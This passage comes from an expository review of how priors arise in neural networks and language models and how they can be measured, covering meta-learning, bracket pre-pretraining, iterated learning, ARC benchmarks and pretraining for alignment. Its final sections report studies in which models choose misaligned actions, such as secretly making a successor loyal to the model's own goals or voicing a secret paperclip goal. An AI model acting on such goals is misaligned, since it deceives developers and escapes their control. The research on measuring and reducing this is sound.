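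McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 artificial languages not used in meta-training, and compared it with a Bayesian learner Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi published in 2022. In the 2023 preprint (*Nature Communications* published a later version in 2025), the meta-trained network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days to learn one language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes.

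This speed let them train the network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, a dataset the Bayesian learner could not handle. With all the data, the meta-trained network was barely better than the ordinary one, with a perplexity of 19.67 against 19.75 in the preprint. The advantage was greater when data were scarce, as one would expect of a prior. A small network trained on one thirty-second of the text reached 51.2 with meta-training and 57.4 without. But large networks with very little text gained almost nothing. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network needs a certain amount of English to adjust biases it formed on languages with at most ten symbols, and that a large network has more weights to adjust.

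To look for the chosen prior after the training on English, they tested two abilities that it should have strengthened. One was handling phrases that repeat a pattern, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The other was expecting a sentence to be repeated immediately, which the prior should have encouraged because some of the artificial languages contained strings made of two identical halves. The meta-trained network expected such repeats more strongly than the ordinary one, and it usually handled long chains of phrases better. The prior had little effect elsewhere. On one broad set of grammar tests, leaving out the questions about such chains reduced the meta-trained network's advantage to almost nothing (73.3 per cent correct against 73.2).

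McCoy and Griffiths call their method prior-training and distinguish it from pretraining. Pretraining gives a network information that helps it with a later task, and changes its inductive biases only as a by-product. Prior-training targets these biases directly by optimizing how well the network learns afterwards. McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary pretraining on the same languages and found that it did not work well for this purpose.

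### A prior or a good place to start?

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the method only gives the network favourable initial weights and does not instil a prior.

Their argument depends on what a prior does during learning. Taking logarithms in Bayes' theorem shows that the most probable hypothesis h, given data d, is the one that minimises

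−log P(d | h) − log P(h)

The first term measures how badly the hypothesis fits the data, and the second penalises hypotheses that were improbable before the data were seen. A Bayesian learner takes both into account throughout learning, but McCoy and Griffiths's network minimises only the first when it is trained on a new language. Well and colleagues add that a prior covers a range of hypotheses, while a set of starting weights is a single point.

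McCoy and Griffiths could reply that starting weights act as a prior if training is short, because the weights will then end up close to where they began. An earlier mathematical result supports this for a simple kind of statistical model. Well and colleagues object that the result's assumptions do not hold for this network, and that nothing in the method determines how long training should last. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the data, depending on how much data there was. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network fitted its training strings increasingly well but fitted new strings worse. They found this overfitting in all 56 languages, though it was hard to see in those where most of the test strings had also appeared in training.

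The marble bags show why the number of passes matters. A learner with the prior Beta(10, 10) who draws one black marble assigns a probability of 0.52 to the next one being black. Thinking about the same marble again should not change that probability, but if the learner mistakenly counted it as fifty separate marbles, the probability would rise to 0.86. Repeated passes through the same strings affect a network in a broadly similar way, gradually reducing the influence of whatever it started with.

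Well and colleagues also criticise McCoy and Griffiths for scoring the networks on only the 25 most common strings in each language. They retested one of the networks on a language in which every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. A learner has to count to get the long strings right.

| Training strings | Most As in any training string | Score on the 25 most common strings | Most As before the network miscounts |
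|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian learner finds the exact rule from 1,000 strings, so it can count to any number. The network never finds the rule, even from 100,000 strings, and beyond its counting limit it ends the strings earlier and earlier. Well and colleagues conclude that the network approximates Bayesian learning much less closely than its perfect scores suggest.

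That conclusion is right, but the top row of their table also supports the other side. After training on ten strings, none with more than four As, the network could count to 51. Meta-training must have given it a strong bias towards counting. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both facts: meta-training gives a network useful circuits, such as an approximate counter, but no general preference for simplicity. If so, designers should choose training languages that teach the circuits they need. The language ab, abab, ababab is simpler than ab, aabb, aaabbb, but only the second would teach a network to count.

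Some of this dispute is about the definition of "prior". If a prior has to be a term that the learner keeps weighing throughout learning, the network has an inductive bias but no prior. The disagreement that matters to a designer is about how long the bias lasts. A Bayesian prior's influence weakens only with new evidence, while the network's bias also weakens with more training on old evidence. Anyone relying on that bias would have to know when training will stop, so it is a poor basis for trusting an agent that never stops learning.

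### Brackets, music and cellular automata

Pretraining a language model takes enormous amounts of text, and several teams have tried to shorten it by first training the model on structured data that has no meaning, a step they call pre-pretraining. The data may be strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, or the states of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses abstract data from simple algorithms, and *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses formal logical derivations. The purpose of the derivations is to shape the model's general biases, not to teach it logic.

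Early results were promising. According to *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which searches automatically for programs that generate such data, Michael Hu and colleagues found that a billion-weight model trained on brackets could reach the same final loss (prediction error) with 33 per cent fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). They proposed that the brackets, which nest inside one another much as clauses do, gave the model a grammatical prior.

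Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this explanation. They trained models of three sizes on four mixtures of text, with and without a short initial stage of training on brackets. In nine of the twelve cases, the brackets raised the average score on ten standard benchmarks by at least 0.6 percentage points. If a grammatical prior were responsible, the models should also have become better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Only one of the twelve improved at this by more than its score fluctuated during training. But all twelve became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, seven of them by more than their scores fluctuated.

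Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that a model trained on brackets learns to look things up. Closing a bracket correctly requires finding its match, possibly far back in the string. Cellular automata have no grammar but also require looking back at a particular earlier position, and training on them helped almost as much (1.2 points against 1.3 for brackets, at 3 billion weights). Training on removing duplicates from a list, which requires only a running record of past items, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. This fits Fittschen and colleagues' finding that a small circuit for completing repeated patterns accounts for most of the head start from earlier training on text. The designers meant to install a preference for grammatical structure but seem to have installed a lookup skill instead. Choosing the training data did not give them control over what the model learned, and developers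 who hope to instil values through pretraining text have the same difficulty.

Other attempts to give models a prior for grammar have had mixed results. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, and tested them on grammatical rules that children hear few or no direct examples of. For example, the question form of "The man who did read the book will leave" begins with "will", even though "did" comes first. The models did better than chance with only 10 million words, but learned less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew. Yang and colleagues then added three kinds of inductive bias. These improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the rare constructions, where a prior ought to matter most.

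When structured data help, their structure may be only part of the reason. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these models needed about 60 per cent as many tokens to reach the same loss as a model that skipped the first stage. Their weights also changed less during the language stage, which suggests that they began it with weights closer to those they needed. But random numbers, which contain no structure to learn, also lowered the loss a little. None of the structured data reliably improved the models' scores on language tests, and starting with English Wikipedia worked much better than any of them.

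Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that an apparent prior can come from a poorly chosen starting point. They reproduced an earlier experiment, in which training on cellular automata improved a model's perplexity by 5.4 per cent. They then reduced the scale of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This change alone improved the perplexity of the model not trained on cellular automata by 9.0 per cent, and when both models had the change, the difference between them disappeared.

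With the best starting weights Stern and colleagues could find, adding structured data to 50 or 100 million tokens of text still helped, but the advantage had gone by a billion tokens, which is how a real prior should behave. However, training on structured data takes computation. When they held the total computation fixed, using some of it on structured data never gave a lower loss on ordinary text, and training again on the same 100 million tokens of text was a better use of it.

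Yamaguchi and colleagues report more lasting benefits. In their longest runs, a model with 3 billion weights was still more than a point ahead on the benchmarks after 100 billion tokens, and on one mixture of text the brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of training. Stern and colleagues looked mainly at loss and used models of less than a billion weights, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But Stern and colleagues point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues never varied the starting weights. Until someone varies them at the larger scale, it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the brackets themselves.

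Stern and colleagues also found that models that had learned to predict brackets, cellular automata or computer code began to lose the ability as soon as they switched to ordinary text. When the researchers instead made the same data 5 per cent of every batch throughout training, the models kept the ability and continued to improve, although their performance on ordinary text did not reliably benefit. A designer who wants a trained-in prior to last may therefore have to keep including the relevant data throughout training.

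A model could forget how to predict brackets and still keep the more general skill it learned from them. Stern and colleagues doubt this, because the models also got worse at code, which shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary text. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring the lookup skill itself in their longest runs. After 100 billion tokens, the models that had started with brackets were still slightly better at repeating the list of nouns on one mixture of text, but slightly worse on the other.

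## How can an agent's prior be measured from its behaviour?

Yamaguchi and colleagues identified what their models had learned from the brackets by testing for a skill they had chosen in advance. An auditor who does not know what to look for needs a more general way to measure a prior. Measuring a prior is difficult because any single answer combines it with the evidence in the question. If a model predicts that a 70-year-old man will live to 84, the prediction reflects both the model's prior about men's lifespans and the fact that this man has already reached 70.

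### Guesses that generate the next question

Iterated learning measures an agent's prior by removing the influence of the evidence. The experimenter shows the agent some data and asks for a guess about what produced them. The experimenter then generates new data as if that guess were true, shows the agent only the new data, and asks again. After enough rounds the original data no longer affect the guesses, and under certain conditions the distribution of guesses approaches the agent's prior.

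Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, h1 and h2, and gives h1 a prior probability of 0.8. Each round produces either datum a or datum b. Datum a has a probability of 0.9 under h1 and 0.3 under h2. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's posterior probability for h1 is 0.72/0.78 ≈ 0.923 after a and 0.08/0.22 ≈ 0.364 after b. The agent samples its guess from this posterior, so after b it guesses h1 about 36 per cent of the time.

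If its last guess was h1, the chance that it guesses h1 again is 0.9 × 0.923 + 0.1 × 0.364 = 0.867. If its last guess was h2, the chance that it moves to h1 is 0.3 × 0.923 + 0.7 × 0.364 = 0.531. The share of guesses at h1, s, stops changing when departures from h1 balance arrivals:

s × (1 − 0.867) = (1 − s) × 0.531

The solution is s = 0.8, which is the prior probability of h1. If an agent starts at h2, its chance of guessing h1 rises quickly towards this value, reaching 53 per cent after one round, 71 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three.

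An agent with the same prior that always picks the likelier hypothesis will guess h1 after datum a and h2 after datum b. It stays at h1 with probability 0.9 and moves there from h2 with probability 0.3, so it settles at guessing h1 75 per cent of the time. This figure comes from the probabilities of the data and is almost no guide to the prior, since any prior for h1 between 0.25 and 0.875 would produce it. With a prior above 0.875, the agent would guess h1 every time, even after datum b.

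Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. In 2007 Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed that the guesses come to follow the prior distribution if every learner in the chain has the same prior, samples from its posterior, and assumes the likelihoods that generate the data. The likelihood condition is easy to break. If the experimenter in the example generated a with probability 0.8 under h1 and 0.4 under h2, while the agent still assumed 0.9 and 0.3, the sampling agent would settle at 76 per cent. An agent that biases its guesses to avoid errors with worse consequences, like the thrower who disliked effort, would break the sampling condition.

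### GPT-4's expectations

Psychologists have used the method on people for years. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied it to GPT-4. In one task they gave the model a man's age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then picked the next man's age at random between 1 and that prediction. For each task they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds, with the model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words) at 1.

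The chains settled after about two rounds for lifespans and eleven for film takings. The most common values matched those from earlier experiments on people, although Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. People overestimate how long the pharaohs reigned, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, but GPT-4's guesses were more realistic.

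A measured prior should also help to predict what the model does next. Zhu and Griffiths measured GPT-4's expectations about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, then used them to predict its answers to new questions of the same kind. For proteins that switch genes on, predictions from the measured prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for predictions from a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger with the measured prior. The gains are small, but these questions came with results from 8 to 32 DNA fragments in each group, and any prior has little effect with that much data.

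They also used the method on questions that GPT-4 tended to avoid answering directly. The method gave a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI. In each round they gave GPT-4 a year for an earlier milestone, picked at random between 2024 and its previous answer. The result is GPT-4's prior only if GPT-4 assigns the milestone equal probability in every year of that range, and there is no particular reason to think it does.

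### False priors

In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. That prediction set the chance of heads for the next ten flips it saw. Over repeated rounds, its predictions drifted towards all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as a prior like the one people show in similar tasks. It is a strange prior to hold about coins, and it also resembles the lopsided theory of the marble bags.

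Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. A model with no expectations about coins that sees seven heads in ten flips would predict 70 in a hundred. Ten new flips at that rate might produce eight heads or six, and the model copies that proportion too. The proportion wanders until it reaches zero or ten heads in ten, where it stays. Because the expected proportion is the same after each step, a chain that starts with seven heads has a 70 per cent chance of ending with all heads. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

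Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different places. A prior should not depend on the starting point, but the copying model's final guesses do. GPT-4o mini behaved like the copying model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each produced the same distribution from every start, but none favoured the two extremes. The Claude models' guesses centred on half heads, and Llama's were mostly low. GPT-4o ended at nearly all heads wherever it started. It never predicted zero heads, so it could get stuck only at the other end. Cui and Yu do not think GPT-4o believes that coins always land heads.

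GPT-4o's results therefore show that a chain can reach the same distribution from any starting point without revealing the agent's prior. The same is true of the agent that always picks the likelier hypothesis, which settles at 75 per cent from either start. Cui and Yu's check can rule out a distribution as the prior, but passing the check doesn't prove that the distribution is the prior. This weakens their conclusion that the models were sampling lifespans, which they inferred because every model reached the same distribution from any starting age. A model with one fixed answer for each age, such as 78 for a man of 20 and 94 for a man of 90, would also pass, because the experimenter picks each new age at random. Its chain would contain no early deaths, even if the model had learned that some men die young.

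A more direct check is to ask each agent the same question many times. After datum b, the sampling agent guesses h1 about a third of the time, and the other agent never does.

### The prior a model states and the one it uses

It would be simpler to ask a model what its prior is. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked language models to estimate the weight a simple formula should give each of a patient's measurements when predicting a diagnosis, and the uncertainty of each estimate. They worded each request 100 ways and combined the answers into a prior for the formula. In a study of urinary tract infections among people with dementia, the formula needed fewer labelled cases with these priors than with an uninformative one, so it reached accurate predictions more than six months sooner.

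Capstick and colleagues then checked whether GPT-3.5 used the prior it had stated when it made predictions itself. They gave it random measurements and no examples, told it to predict as a linear formula would, and worked out the formula's weights from its answers. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximum difference), the stated and used priors differed by 0.15 to 0.39 across five medical data sets. The weights the model used were often close to zero, as if it had few expectations about the disease.

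The stated prior might misrepresent the information the model has learned, or the model might fail to use that information. Capstick and colleagues suspect the second explanation. Either way, an auditor who relied on the stated prior would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

They also tested how GPT-3.5 updated. They applied Bayes' theorem to the prior it had used and 25 real cases, then compared the result with the weights the model used after seeing the same cases. The two roughly matched for diabetes but not for heart disease.

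### Is there one prior to measure?

Iterated learning assumes that a language model learns from its prompt by Bayesian inference with a fixed prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this using a rule that applies to any Bayesian learner when the order of the data carries no information. Such a learner can't expect its own forecast to rise or fall, because if it did, it would already have changed the forecast.

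Take an agent with the prior Beta(1, 1) that has drawn one black marble from a new bag. It gives the next marble a 2/3 chance of being black. If that marble is black, its forecast will rise to 3/4, and if it is white, the forecast will fall to 1/2. Weighted by the agent's own probabilities, the average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is where it started. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In terms of forecasts, the property is

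P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | data) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | data) for every k ≥ 1

Here the data are the first n outcomes and Zₙ₊ₖ is the outcome k steps later. The agent has to give the next marble and the hundredth marble from now the same chance of being black.

The experimenter can run this test without knowing the prior. The model reads a list of outcomes and continues it many times, and the experimenter checks whether later items in the continuations have the same average as earlier ones. The experimenter also compares how strongly items are related at different distances from each other.

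Violating the martingale property is more serious than having a badly chosen prior, because no prior over the share of black marbles can then produce the model's forecasts. Suppose a model gives the next marble a 2/3 chance of being black after one black marble, 0.9 after two black marbles, and 0.5 after one of each. Before the second marble is drawn, its average forecast for the third is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.77, but the martingale property requires this average to equal the current forecast of 2/3. Fitting a prior of the form Beta(a, a) would give a = 1 from the first forecast and a = 0.25 from the forecast after two black marbles. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, forecasts for an endless sequence come from a prior over the share of black marbles exactly when the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their joint probability, and the martingale property follows from that.

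Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on three kinds of data:

- **Coin-like outcomes.** After 50 outcomes, most models passed when they continued the list for 25 more, though GPT-4 failed in two of three settings. When they continued for 100 more, failures were frequent.
- **Numbers from a bell curve.** Every model tested failed clearly except GPT-3.5, which departed from the Bayesian forecasts in other settings.
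- **Short descriptions of patients.** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested on these, both failed.

They also measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrank as the list grew. It shrank more slowly than Bayes' theorem requires for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the list was short.

The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than they look. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations for this reason, so the results for bell curves and patients are stronger evidence.

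A deeper objection is that the model may not treat the order of flips as irrelevant. Lists in real text contain streaks, trends and repeating patterns, and a forecaster that gave those some probability could make forecasts that drift without breaking Bayes' theorem. So the failures count against a single stable prior over the share of heads, but not against every Bayesian description of the model. They still make a prior harder to measure, because the prior that best describes a model after ten flips may not describe it after fifty. All these models are several generations old, but newer ones would not necessarily pass. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin-like data than the larger version of GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues think that later training to follow instructions may be the reason.

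### Skill relative to priors and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) set out to measure how well a system learns, and had to account for priors because they can make a poor learner look good. He points out that a person who plays chess well must have learned to, since nobody is born knowing chess. A program's developers might have written its skill in, or trained it on more games than any person could play. Developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data.

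Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into skill. Leaving out some weights, the contribution of each task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the agent could not have got from its starting state and from whatever worked in training. The definition of priors compares the lengths of computer programs:

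priors = (H(S) − H(S | start)) / H(S)

H(S) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task. H(S | start) is the length of the shortest program that produces that solution given the agent as it was before training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits without the starting agent and 400 with it, the starting agent saves 600 of the 1,000 bits, so its priors are 0.6. Experience is the relevant new information that the agent receives during training, measured on the same scale.

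Suppose two agents reach the same skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.2 for both, and each needs 0.2 of experience. An agent with priors of 0.6 scores 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25 per unit of skill, while one with priors of 0.2 scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. The second agent counts as twice as intelligent because it started with lower priors.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a large language model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Even a rough estimate would require a list of the pretraining data relevant to the task, and few people outside the developer can see that data. A complete list would still not be enough, because a model might combine a thousand loosely relevant documents into most of a solution.

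Chollet's measure has both priors and experience in the denominator, so counting pretraining as one rather than the other changes the total only to the extent that the model learned inefficiently from its text. In that sense, the measure requires knowing how much relevant information built-in and learned priors supply together, but not how much each supplies.

Chollet accepted that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) was meant to allow such comparisons. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second. The puzzles assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet also wrote that nobody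 should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about geometry, programming and puzzles, and often about ARC itself. Some models have used ARC's numbering of colours without being given it.

### Where the ARC tests stand

The second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, is nearly solved. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, and that four teams passed 85 per cent.

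ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The benchmark counts actions as well as wins, so it directly measures how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent in the spring. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra could finish almost every game. With its best software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

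The software that connects a model to the game makes a large difference. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model writes from one move to the next. The other version uses the provider's tools, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning.

| Model | Standard software | Provider's software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

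The first row is from ARC Prize and the others are from Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard software, 81.2 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who saw only the standard scores might blame weak priors about games, when the model was losing its earlier reasoning between moves.

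GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is also hard to interpret, because counting actions measures the experience in Chollet's formula but not the priors. A model that needs half as many actions as a person may be a better learner, or it may have started with far more relevant knowledge of games. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. Faisal reports that the test's successor, ARC-AGI-4, should arrive in early 2027 and will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

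An agent's learning during a test can be much easier to see than its prior knowledge. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Nobody trained its weights on the test games. It learned each game only through its prompt and a set of files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Anyone can read those files, but the language model that wrote them has 176 billion weights and a pretraining history that nobody can summarise in the same way.

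A few systems come closer to what Chollet had in mind. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles in the original ARC and 7 per cent in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program uses hand-written detectors for core knowledge to guide a search for short rules that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One could list nearly everything that went into these two systems, including design choices such as how Vakde's network encodes a cell's position. Both scored far below Chen's winning system, but the gap does not measure the value of pretraining, since the systems also differ in size, design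 and computing power.

### The prior in force

Even a perfect measurement of a prior would not show where it came from, as with agents B and C and their marble bags. Iterated learning settles at 0.8 whether a designer built that prior in or the agent learned it over years of experience.

Zhu and Griffiths showed that GPT-4's expectations about lifespans resemble people's, but they say it remains unclear how such models acquire these priors from human text. Finding out would require comparing models with different training. A prior's origin may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know how an agent will treat its next few observations, provided the agent's prior is still 0.8 when those observations arrive.

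## Do language models keep the priors they get from pretraining?

A language model goes through several rounds of training, and each round can change the priors left by the one before. The prompt then adds more evidence. A prior from pretraining may therefore be strong, weak or gone by the time the model answers a user.

### Who chose a language model's priors?

The priors of language models are hard to classify as either trained-in or learned. They look trained in because developers choose the text and design the later training. But developers can't read all the text they choose, and nobody specified most of what the model learns from it. Even a small research model may train on 500 billion tokens, which would take a person nearly 3,000 years to read without a break.

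In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, up to the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this particular goal. The developers chose training text that contained the idea, without choosing to teach the model that a secretive AI wants paperclips.

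### Four models with the same post-training

To test how much such text matters, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying the text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced most text about AI and about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, with other web text. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

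The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a choice of two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions and left out the other 1,503, so that the researchers could test whether any effect would generalise.

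All four models then went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions that the documents covered. After post-training, this rate also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After, as "an AI assistant" | After, as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
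|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The model with extra text about well-behaved AI finished at 9 per cent, against 34 per cent for the model with ordinary text. On the held-back questions the figures were 7 and 31 per cent, so the first model had not just memorised the right answers.

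The third row doesn't fit easily with the idea that models become what they read about. Extra text about badly behaved AI made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it did better than the models trained on ordinary or filtered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. That can't be the whole explanation, because part of the improvement came before post-training. The model's rate of misaligned choices dropped sharply near the start of midtraining (the last 9 per cent of training before post-training), although the share of documents about badly behaved AI had not changed. The researchers found no obvious fault in their set-up that would explain the drop.

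Timing mattered too. Models that saw the documents about badly behaved AI only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it, finished at 42 and 43 per cent, well above the model with ordinary text. They had seen only about a tenth as much of the artificial text. Someone who knew what was in each model's training data, but not when the model saw it, would probably have ranked the finished models wrongly.

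### What the experiment can attribute

This half of the crossed experiment varies pretraining and holds post-training fixed, so the gap between 34 and 9 per cent must come from either the pretraining text or chance. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much results vary from run to run. A 25-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the 6-point gap between ordinary and filtered text might be.

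The experiment can't divide a finished model's behaviour into a share due to pretraining and a share due to post-training. Between the first two columns of results, where the prompts are most alike, the same post-training lowered the rate by 24 points in the model that had read about badly behaved AI and by 4 points in the model with ordinary text. It raised the rate by 3 points in the model that had read about well-behaved AI. A different post-training could have produced a different pattern. The safety examples used here were mostly about refusing harmful requests, not about an AI that seeks power or avoids being shut down. Leading developers also use much heavier post-training, and the 25-point gap might not persist after it.

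It is also unclear which feature of the documents caused the effect. They described situations very like the test questions and explained why the AI had rejected the other option. When Tice and colleagues instead used fiction with admirable AI characters, it helped much less. The extra documents also made little difference to the models' scores on a test of broad personality traits. So the models probably kept a fairly specific expectation about what an AI does in this kind of dilemma, rather than a generally good character, after post-training. The result for filtered text is also ambiguous, because the filter removed favourable and neutral writing about AI as well as unfavourable writing, which may have left the model with little idea of how an AI would behave.

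### Values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, isolated the effect of timing more cleanly. They started from a constitution of 35 articles setting out the values they wanted an assistant to have. A language model then wrote first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, from the point of view of someone with those values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text.

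One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, a second only at the end of pretraining, and a third not at all. All three then had the same post-training, on answers written to express the same values.

On a set of moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with early comments chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the model with none. Late comments did not improve the results on the dilemmas, but they were enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. In a smaller model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on a fifth of the text, early comments improved the results on the dilemmas by only about 2 points. Minder and colleagues infer that small experiments may underestimate what pretraining can do, although two sizes with one run each are weak evidence of a trend.

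These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose documents about well-behaved AI worked about as well when they came at the very end. The results may differ because those documents closely resembled the test questions. A model may be able to learn a specific expectation from late training alone, but need much longer exposure before it applies a set of values to unfamiliar cases. This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different models, data and post-training.

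The early comments improved the model's choices in the dilemmas only if post-training matched them. Minder and colleagues repeated the post-training with the same questions but ordinary answers from public data sets, and the benefit did not appear. A model can therefore keep a prior from pretraining without showing it in its behaviour, much as rats can know a pattern and ignore it after an error. An auditor who tested only the version with ordinary answers might conclude that the model had learned nothing about such dilemmas from the comments.

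Minder and colleagues also traced a prior to its source. The post-training answers cited articles of the constitution by number. The researchers removed every answer that cited a particular article, post-trained the models on the rest, and then asked them questions to which that article was relevant. The model that had never seen the comments never cited the missing article. The model with early comments cited it at 21 per cent of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. Those citations must have come from pretraining, because the model had seen the article nowhere else. This is about as clear as behavioural evidence of a prior's origin can be, but the researchers could obtain it only because they controlled both stages of training.

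Later training weakened the values, whatever their source. After training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, every model did worse on the dilemmas and on questions about the constitution, though the models with early comments still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training restored most of the lost performance.

### Compassion for animals

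In a smaller experiment, a prior faded much faster. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of a post-trained 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 artificial documents in which AI systems show concern for animals, and a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and scored them on a test of compassionate reasoning.

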